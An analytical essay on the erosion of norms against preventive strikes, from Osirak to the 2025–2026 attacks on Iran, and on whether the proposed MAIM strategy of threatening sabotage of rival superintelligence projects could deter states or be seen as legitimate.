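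The fairest comparison with 1981 is the period from 13 to 21 June 2025, when Israel was attacking without American bombers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called its strikes "unilateral", according to Galbraith, and Opinio Juris reports that several Council members condemned them on the first day. But on 16 June the G7 leaders affirmed that Israel had a right to defend itself. Britain, France, Japan and the United States, which had all voted to condemn Israel in 1981, joined that statement. Japan did so despite having strongly condemned Israel's attack on 13 June.

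This comparison is better evidence of erosion than the Council's failure to act, because the attacker and four of the states judging it were the same both times. But the targets differed considerably. Iraq, unlike Iran, had satisfied its inspectors, and Iran was firing missiles at Israel by the time the G7 leaders met.

The Security Council vote of 11 March 2026 is harder to interpret. Bahrain drafted Resolution 2817 for the Gulf states, and 135 governments, about 70% of the UN's members, co-sponsored it. The resolution condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours "in the strongest terms" and did not mention the attack that had started the war, as India's World reports. Thirteen Council members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. Russia also drafted a resolution asking "all parties" to stop fighting, but it failed.

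A government could sponsor that text because it thought the attack on Iran was justified, because it feared President Trump, or because Iranian missiles had hit Bahrain and Kuwait. The 135 signatures are therefore weak evidence about the norm against preventive strikes. They do show that most governments were willing to defend the territory of small states against force in a text that left out the force used against Iran.

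### Penalties have shrunk

In 1981 the IAEA's board condemned Israel within a week of its attack, and the agency later cut off technical aid to the country. Iran tried for something similar in September 2025. Its draft resolution for the General Conference "strongly condemned" the "deliberate and unlawful attacks" of June, according to Newsday (2025). Diplomats said that the United States had lobbied against the draft and raised the possibility of cutting US funding for the agency. Iran then postponed the matter for a year, saying that several member states had asked it to.

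On 5 June 2026 Iran's delegation told a special meeting of the IAEA's board that member states must adopt a "zero-tolerance policy" towards attacks on nuclear facilities, according to TASS's *Iran urges IAEA to show zero tolerance to attacks on nuclear sites*. It wanted them to uphold the existing norms and, "where necessary", to create new ones prohibiting attacks on inspected sites under any circumstances. The request for new norms implies that the existing ones have gaps. The delegation also reminded the board that it had condemned Israel in 1981, according to Mehr News' *Iran blasts US strikes on sites under Safeguards Agreement*.

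Iran was still calling for zero tolerance of attacks on nuclear facilities in September, according to Press TV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that same month. Iran's ambassador to Moscow, Kazem Jalali, complained to Vestnik Kavkaza that the agency had never directly condemned the strikes.

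The board can still condemn violators. In March 2022 it voted 26 to 2 to deplore Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear sites. Much of the difference between cases comes from who the violator was and how many supporters it had on the board. The penalties Israel faced in 1981 were also mild to begin with. Its clearest loss that year was in the argument over whether its attack was justified, and that argument has changed the most since then.

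Some Western ministers treated the legality of the 2026 U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran as a secondary question. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the attack under international law would have "relatively little effect". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that international law "isn't the only framework you can apply". Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, called the operation "absolutely justified" and left its legality to the lawyers. PBS News' *World reacts as U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war* reports that many governments condemned Iran's response without commenting on the first strikes.

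Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who collected the ministers' remarks for Just Security, think fear of Trump explains only part of this mildness. In January 2026 the Iranian government had killed many thousands of protesters and had threatened to attack its neighbours if anyone attacked Iran. They suggest many observers no longer considered the government a legitimate member of the international community. They also blame the Security Council for leaving Israel to deal with Iran alone.

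If they are right about Iran's standing, the mild reaction may be specific to Iran, and a strike on a less isolated country could still draw a response like that of 1981. But their complaint about the Council would apply much more widely, since any state with a dangerous neighbour and no hope of a Council majority could make it.

Open talk of preventive force is weaker evidence of erosion, because Begin and Bush argued for it decades ago. The American legal position has changed more. The US government rejected the argument for preventive force after the Osirak raid, but in April 2026 the State Department's legal adviser defended a version of it.

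### Hardly anyone calls the attacks lawful

A new right to strike nuclear programmes would need governments to say that it exists, and even the attackers' supporters have mostly avoided saying so. According to Galbraith, only Israel clearly backed the American bombing at the Council meeting on 22 June 2025. In February 2026 the prime ministers of Canada and Australia used almost identical sentences to support the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", as quoted in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), but neither claimed in that sentence that the attack was legal.

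Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, was more open than most supporters of the war in admitting that the operation did not comply with the norms, though he called it "justified for global security". This position keeps the rule and excuses one breach of it. But if several governments excuse every breach by the same two states, the rule will do little to restrain those states.

The attackers also keep offering legal justifications. In its defence of the 2026 war, the State Department says that the American letter of June 2025 built on nine earlier letters to the UN Security Council since 2021, though it then lists ten dates (Jewish Virtual Library has the text). Trump, however, has said that he doesn't need international law and that only his "own morality" constrains him, according to Just Security's reply to Shany and Cohen. The Carnegie Endowment thinks many of his officials and many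 lawmakers also regard international law as irrelevant. The United States therefore only partly meets the Nicaragua test, because its lawyers still write legal justifications but its president says he doesn't need them.

Objections have also continued. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the 2026 strikes unlawful and condemned Iran's retaliation, and the African Union condemned both. The Institute of International Law (2026), a learned society, issued a declaration on the war on 31 March. Ten weeks earlier, after the American operation in Venezuela, it had expressed "grave concern" about recurring violations.

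Legal doubts affected what governments did as well as what they said. Spain and Italy gave legal reasons for refusing the use of bases. Portugal, France and Britain took particular care over the legal risk of assisting the United States when it used their bases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Use of third-state air bases by the United States*. Those precautions suggest that the governments thought the rule still applied.

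Governments apply the rule selectively, though. In the week of the February attack, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion. Shany and Cohen point out that some states that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion when it began. So both camps still accuse their adversaries of breaking the ban on force, but the ban does less to protect a country when the governments judging the attack are friendly with the attacker.

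### Has anyone else used the precedent?

Lawyers have warned since June 2025 that other states will copy the reasoning. ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* predicts that governments could use it to attack whenever they like, and a scholars' petition on Völkerrechtsblog expresses grave concern about the erosion of the rules on force. Confirming these forecasts would require an official statement in which another government cites the attacks on Iraq, Syria or Iran to justify its own use of force, and no such statement seems to be on record.

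Governments sometimes cite precedents of this kind. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin invoked Kosovo to defend Russia's annexation of Crimea. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, he made a preventive argument, warning that the country might acquire nuclear weapons. But he claimed self-defence under Article 51, and he mentioned the American invasion of Iraq to accuse the West of hypocrisy rather than to support his legal case.

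India described its 2019 air strike on a militant camp in Pakistan as "non-military preemptive action". That resembles the language Israel uses, but the target was an armed group and Indian officials did not cite an Israeli raid. Only Israel has plainly treated the Osirak raid as a precedent, as Begin said it should.

Russia and China condemned the attacks on Iran, so they would find them awkward to cite as precedent. A government planning its own strike would probably plead self-defence on its own facts rather than rely on another state's disputed case. It might still be influenced by how few consequences the attackers faced, but that influence would be undocumented and very hard to distinguish from what the government would have done anyway. Clearer evidence that the norm had weakened would be a letter to the Security Council in which a state other than Israel or the United States justified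 a strike as its last chance to stop a rival's weapons programme, or as part of a war that had never ended.

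## Could the threat of sabotage deter a rival AI project?

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed turning preventive force into a standing threat against AI projects. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state trying to build superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

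Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the paper makes both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that great powers will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. The recommendation is that they make this threat more stable, because that is the safest path available. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is a mistake.

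### Why would a state fear a rival's superintelligence?

States would have a reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control might use it to invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and perhaps to disarm other countries' nuclear forces. Losing control would endanger everybody, including the rival's allies.

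Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, say that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. This is an extreme commitment problem, since nobody could pressure the winner of the AI race to keep its promises.

Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Progress might then become so fast that a lead of a few months would be unbeatable.

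In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that one country would get far ahead in AI. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025, and say it could probably steal American models if it fell further behind. Nuclear forces might also survive an AI-enabled attack, in which case superintelligence would not give its owner complete dominance.

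Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that new scientific ideas still need testing and new products still need factories, so an advantage in AI could take years to become an advantage in power.

However, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), security officials may take the threat of a decisive advantage more seriously as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. When Mazarr wrote, apparently in early 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

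### From spying to open attack

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would first spy on each other's AI projects, as they presumably do already. If a project looked dangerous, they would move to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on its facilities. In the last steps, they would threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any stage, and the attacker would learn whether a milder measure had been enough.

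Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to each other in advance, so that a rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. They want governments to discuss which projects are unacceptable, limit how heavily they protect projects against sabotage, and eventually agree to inspections.

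Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal version of such deterrence needs no treaty. They hope it would hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on a system they could verify.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both depend on each side being unable to protect something it values. Under MAD, a state that attacks faces punishment afterwards. MAIM relies instead on the threat to stop a state's AI project from succeeding, before that state has attacked anyone.

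| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables or delays the project |
| What must remain vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
| What each side must preserve | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to watch and sabotage its rival |

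Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. A 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues was closer to the nuclear model. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they suggested that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Under MAIM, states would instead threaten to attack such infrastructure.

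Hendrycks and Khoja accept that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is not based on retaliation, and compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Like those attacks, sabotage could leave outsiders knowing less about the rival's programme if the rival rebuilt it somewhere harder to watch.

The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what a secure ability to retaliate adds. A nuclear first strike breaks even when the value of winning equals

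V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage suffered if that fails, and I is the cost of launching the attack. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If the strike has an even chance of working, winning must be worth 1,020 to justify it. If the chance is only one in ten, winning must be worth 9,100.

In the model, there is no such protection in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Once the winner has a working system, the loser has no credible second strike, and it would share in the disaster if the winner lost control. Under MAIM, the losing side would try to act before the winner has a working system.

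#### Is denial enough?

The threat of sabotage may be a weak deterrent. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in 2025 that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

Suppose a state values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and must spend 20 to pursue it. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, the attempt has an expected value of 100(1 − *q*) − 20. The state expects to lose by trying only if sabotage works more than 80% of the time.

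The state may also fear that its rival is cheating. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that the rival will secretly win if it stops its own project, and it counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Sabotage must then work about 86% of the time to deter the state. MAIM therefore requires assurance that the rival is not cheating, as well as threats.

Adding punishment makes deterrence much easier. If the state is certain to face an attack that also does damage worth 50 elsewhere, sabotage has to work only 30% of the time to deter it in the original case. But this threatens much more than an AI project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes the dilemma: denial is less provocative but probably too weak, while punishment is a stronger threat but more likely to start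 a war.

A state is easier to deter if it doubts that it can control the AI it is building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing endangers even the likely winner, partly because it leaves less time to make the system safe. Suppose the state thinks there is an even chance that its superintelligence would escape its control, and assigns that outcome a value of zero. The expected value of the prize falls to 50, and sabotage would have to succeed only 60% of the time to deter it. If the state counted loss of control as a catastrophe, the required success rate would be lower still.

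Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if the rival carried on. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Slowing the race in these ways would be a real benefit, but deterrence would still have failed to prevent it.

### Can a rival see the danger coming?

MAIM requires governments to recognise a dangerous project in time, and Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they can. Large data centres and purchases of advanced chips are fairly easy to see, but they are a poor guide to a country's AI capabilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure than leading American models. Its developers credited better algorithms, which satellite images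 don't reveal.

A breakthrough might also spread through a project faster than an intelligence agency could report it. The agency would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, while the rival hid its progress or put out false information.

The amount of AI research that AI systems already do would be a more direct warning sign than the number of chips. But the laboratories measure this themselves and decide what counts as automated. A foreign government would have good reason to distrust their figures, because a company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid becoming a target.

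Even fairly good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are dangerous, and an agency flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The agency could demand stronger evidence before flagging a project, but it would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

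Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also cite forecasts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. The first point is fair, because frightened governments could attack even if they had never adopted MAIM. But if governments prepare such attacks and regard them as normal, as MAIM recommends, a false alarm could more easily lead to one.

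Inspections would reduce false alarms, and Hendrycks and his colleagues think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish activity that it can't detect without inspectors. The state could threaten something else until its rival lets inspectors in, but the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states would rely first on spying and later on inspections. That works only if spies can find out enough. Spying is also risky because, as Arnold notes, an agency watching for a breakthrough could steal the secrets behind it. Wildeford and Delaney, however, see theft as one way for a lagging state to keep up, which would weaken its motive for attacking.

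### Do the red lines have to be precise?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, in which no single step is large enough to justify attacking the project. MIRI adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers can improve a model considerably after training it. A laboratory could therefore come close to provoking an attack without intending to.

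Hendrycks prefers to draw the red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold. Delaney makes a similar point about NATO, which does not say exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft.

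Those examples show that a threat doesn't need an exact threshold, but they involve acts a country can easily avoid, such as attacking another's power grid or flying into its airspace. An AI laboratory comes closer to automated research every time it improves its tools, so it would have to give up much of its ordinary work to stay well clear of a vague line.

Governments could draw the line earlier. MIRI suggests limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders could monitor more easily. But earlier limits would prevent much useful AI development, so a government would give up more by accepting them and might find it harder to convince others that it would fight to enforce them.

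### Can a state protect its projects, and should it?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures, MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher examine a similar arrangement, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They say it stays stable only while states can see much of each other's projects and can still sabotage them. Both conditions probably held in 2025, when training a leading model took many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but weak enough to let rival governments in.

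They rate the risk of war in this world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They give a race by the United States to dominate AI the same rating for war and a worse one for loss of control. Only an internationally agreed halt gets a low rating on both. These ratings are the judgements of people who openly favour a halt, but they suggest that MAIM, though a poor arrangement, may still be better than an unrestrained race.

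Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could spread its AI work over many sites or move it underground. According to Mazarr, stopping either superpower would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which neither could do without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race.

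The two sides may have different tasks in mind. Disabling a whole country's AI industry would take a very large attack, whereas disrupting one project that depends on a few huge sites would take a much smaller one. If AI development comes to need fewer chips at any one site, disrupting a single project will start to require a larger attack too.

Better protection could also make an open attack more likely, because a state that could no longer use covert sabotage would have to choose between letting its rival continue and attacking openly. Delaney therefore says that supporters of MAIM might advise AI companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals are less tempted to use bombs.

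Researchers at RAND recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr proposes dispersing, concealing and hardening American AI infrastructure so that no one could expect to gain by attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

Protecting AI projects from sabotage is the better policy if AI advances gradually, because a rival that doesn't expect sudden defeat has little reason to try to breach that protection. If recursive self-improvement could give one country a decisive lead within months, the same protection would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. The rival might then attack before the work was finished, much as Yadlin thought Israel had to strike a reactor early.

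### What would a delay be worth?

Sabotage would probably slow a project without ending it, because developers can restore earlier work and replace damaged equipment. MIRI cites the limited damage from Stuxnet as evidence. In the war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has experienced, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He calls this a limited sample. Players in a game also don't risk a real war.

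But a short delay could matter if the leading country was only slightly ahead. A six-month setback would erase a six-month lead if the trailing country kept working. Sabotage would then prevent a monopoly on superintelligence without stopping its development.

The country in the lead would see sabotage as a competitor's attempt to overtake it. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He thinks China could make its demands easier to accept by offering to slow down too. A delay would therefore be most useful if both governments used it to negotiate, though inspectors would still have to check that neither was working in secret.

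### Would sabotage lead to war?

The leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out its threat of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the generals' warning as evidence that vague threats work, but it also counts against their argument. If fear of nuclear retaliation keeps China from attacking American infrastructure, it may also keep China from attacking American data centres. MAIM works only if states fear sabotage enough to stop an AI project but don't fear retaliation enough to refrain from sabotage.

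Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would study the other's AI work with growing suspicion, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes. Arnold describes how this might lead to an attack if each government, like Fearon's gunslingers, tries to strike first because it fears the other will.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states would have these fears in any case, and that a ladder of small steps gives them time to talk. A ladder helps if both governments agree on the order of the steps. But a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as an AI project, so the country under attack could easily regard a limited strike as a more serious attack.

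Delaney estimates a 70% probability that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The product of the three figures is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more.

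That understates the chance of a delay by his own definitions, because the second step already includes a six-month delay. The chance of a delay is therefore 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China delays American AI and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17% is the chance that China's attacks work and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome that most worries MAIM's critics. All three inputs are one researcher's guesses, and he leaves out attacks that provoke a crisis without causing much delay.

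Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and protects itself against misuse and accidents. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The promise would be easiest to keep while neither side was far ahead, and a government would be most tempted to break it just after learning that its rival was pulling away.

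## Would an attack on an AI programme be accepted as legitimate?

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, and strategists disagree about who would be in the wrong if one did.

### Who would be the aggressor?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, the RAND critics of MAIM, as objecting that threatening to sabotage another state's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". They reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance through superintelligence, which can count as an act of war, and that a rival threatening to disrupt the bid is only trying to preserve some balance of power.

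Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think that once security officials understand what superintelligence could do, states will find it easy to justify sabotage to other governments and to their own citizens.

Many people would probably accept the argument for an attack if a government announced that it was building superintelligence to disarm its rivals. Real projects are harder to interpret. Walzer's test of sufficient threat requires an intent to injure, and a company that automates its research may only want to sell better software. A rival could quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead in AI might become "a durable advantage", but that shows only a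 wish to stay ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state would reveal its intentions by how it responded to milder sabotage. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its project, others would have "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. This is weak evidence, because a state with peaceful plans would also fortify its project after sabotage.

Their comparison with 1930 doesn't help much either. Governments came to tolerate nuclear arsenals kept for retaliation, but never accepted a right to attack one another's arsenals first. Strikes on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent. Forty-five years after Osirak, many governments will excuse a particular strike, but hardly any will call it lawful. If they treat attacks on AI programmes the same way, an attacker can expect friendly governments to excuse it and others to condemn it.

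### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

| What affected earlier judgements | Nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran | AI programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | All three states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No treaty forbids building superintelligence |
| Inspectors | The IAEA vouched for Iraq and found Syria and Iran in breach | No international inspectorate |
| Civilian use | Research and some electricity | The same data centres may serve banks, shops and hospitals |
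| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies with customers in many countries |
| Location | The target's own territory | Often the territory of allies or neutral states as well |

The Security Council responded most harshly to the 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor, which had satisfied IAEA inspectors. Even a dangerous AI project breaks no treaty, so its owner could object to an attack much as Iraq did. But no inspectorate could back that complaint the way the IAEA backed Iraq's, and the attacker would have no independent proof either. Most governments would probably believe whichever side they already trusted, which would favour an attacker with many allies.

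Even after an attack, it might be hard to establish what a data centre had been used for. Photographs of al-Kibar seemed to show a reactor, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that the largest cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where they keep each client's work. They can also move that work between regions almost without interruption.

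An attack would harm more parties if the computing facilities were privately owned or located abroad. If China bombed an American company's data centre in the Gulf, it would be attacking the host country as well as American property, and customers elsewhere could lose services. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a state at war might feel compelled to strike computing facilities in neutral countries far from the fighting. A host government could therefore be drawn into a war even if it had not let any other country use its air bases.

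### Drones over the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, according to Fortune (2026). UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of deliberate targeting of such commercial data centres in a military operation.

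Banking and food-delivery apps failed in the Emirates. Amazon urged its customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. Iran damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in March and April, and the company expected full repairs to take months, according to the digital-rights group SMEX.

On 31 March Iranian state media threatened Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and other American companies by name, as NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reports. Two days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) cites only the Guards' own statement for this.

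Accounts of Iran's justification differ. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) says the Guards asserted that the data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian state television said the purpose was to identify the centres' role in those activities. The difference matters legally because an attacker has to establish that a building is a military target before hitting it.

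Governments' reactions reveal little about how they view data centres as targets. The Security Council condemned all of Iran's attacks on its neighbours together, and those attacks hit many places besides data centres. American and Israeli forces may also have attacked data centres. SMEX cites civil society reports that they struck at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Guards.

RUSI suggests that Iran attacked the data centres to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hit facilities its enemies might be using, and disrupt ordinary life. Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project, so although the attacks show that commercial data centres are vulnerable in wartime, they don't show how the world would judge a state that attacked one to prevent superintelligence.

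### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, meaning anything that is not a military objective. According to Just Security, to count as a military objective a data centre must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use.

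A data centre would meet the first condition if it processes military intelligence or runs military AI, but not if it only stores personnel records for civilian park rangers. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon doesn't make all of Amazon's buildings targets, because each building must itself serve the armed forces to qualify. Nor does a data centre qualify just because it was once used to train a military AI system. The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories, but that is true only of those that armed forces use or are about to use.

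No public evidence shows that any armed force used the Gulf data centres. The United States generally requires cloud companies to keep its military data on American soil or on Pentagon premises. According to Just Security, any forces that did use the centres are more likely to have run AI there, close to the fighting, than to have stored data. An attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must presume that it is, so an attack meant to discover what the centres did would be unlawful. If the Guards already had good evidence of military use, the centres could have been lawful targets.

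A data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians can become a military objective as a whole. The attacker must still compare the military advantage with the expected harm to civilians, but lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. If an attacker can't hit only part of a building, the United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and would also expect the attacker to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if that would work and do less harm.

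These rules make it hard to justify striking a commercial AI laboratory. If the company has no settled plan to supply the armed forces, an attacker can't easily claim that the building's purpose is military. The attacker would have to show that military use was almost certain and that the advantage of destroying the building was more than speculative. The case would be even weaker if the attacker feared the laboratory losing control of its AI more than a rival using it. A laboratory about to lose control of a superintelligence might endanger everyone but contribute nothing to military action, so it could still count as civilian.

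Staff are civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR leaves open whether running a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians could count as taking a direct part. The answer could matter to AI engineers, since Israel openly targeted Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025.

These tests apply once an armed conflict exists. An attacker that started the conflict with a preventive strike would also have to justify its resort to force, even if its target was lawful.

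### When the rival is a great power

Iraq and Syria could do little to punish Israel for bombing their reactors. China would have been a far more dangerous target in 1963 and 1964, when American officials discussed attacking its nuclear programme before it could test a bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents.

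President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". William Foster, who led the US arms control agency, recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. In a June 1963 diary entry found by the National Security Archive (2014), Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded White House talk of an "accidental drop" on them. The State Department left the passage out of its published version. Kennedy would not have had to defend either kind of attack in public.

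In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that using open force against China was "unrealistic". They warned that China might retaliate and that an attack would be hard to justify to international opinion. But they thought that with Soviet cooperation, China might quickly give way and the conflict might not escalate.

#### The approach to Moscow

China and the Soviet Union had been quarrelling for years, so Kennedy hoped Moscow would help. In May his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private exchange of views to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in decisions about nuclear weapons.

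When Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the missile force, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that it "involved the Allies so deeply" that the United States could not abandon it at that point. Washington might therefore have had to disappoint its allies to win its rival's consent to an attack.

In July Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", and he could hardly be seen plotting against another communist country.

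American officials then looked at other options. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek, suggested a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. He wanted to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but the plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

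#### Why no strike followed

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against attacking China's nuclear programme. In 1963 he concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power, because American forces would remain vastly superior and China would have reason to be cautious. In April 1964 he added that an attack might delay the programme by only four or five years, could miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and might lead China to retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

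Johnson also expected the attack to damage America's reputation. Critics would say that Washington refused to accept China as a major power, or had singled it out for racist reasons. He thought other countries might accept an attack if China openly violated a worldwide arms control agreement, or if its forces intervened in a war such as the one in Vietnam. But China would probably test a bomb before anyone could negotiate such an agreement.

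On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed but still allowed another approach to Moscow. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter. The president was also campaigning on a "peace platform" and didn't want the Vietnam War to spread to China. International opinion was therefore only one reason for restraint, but officials kept raising it, and the word "unprovoked" suggests it still mattered when they made the decision.

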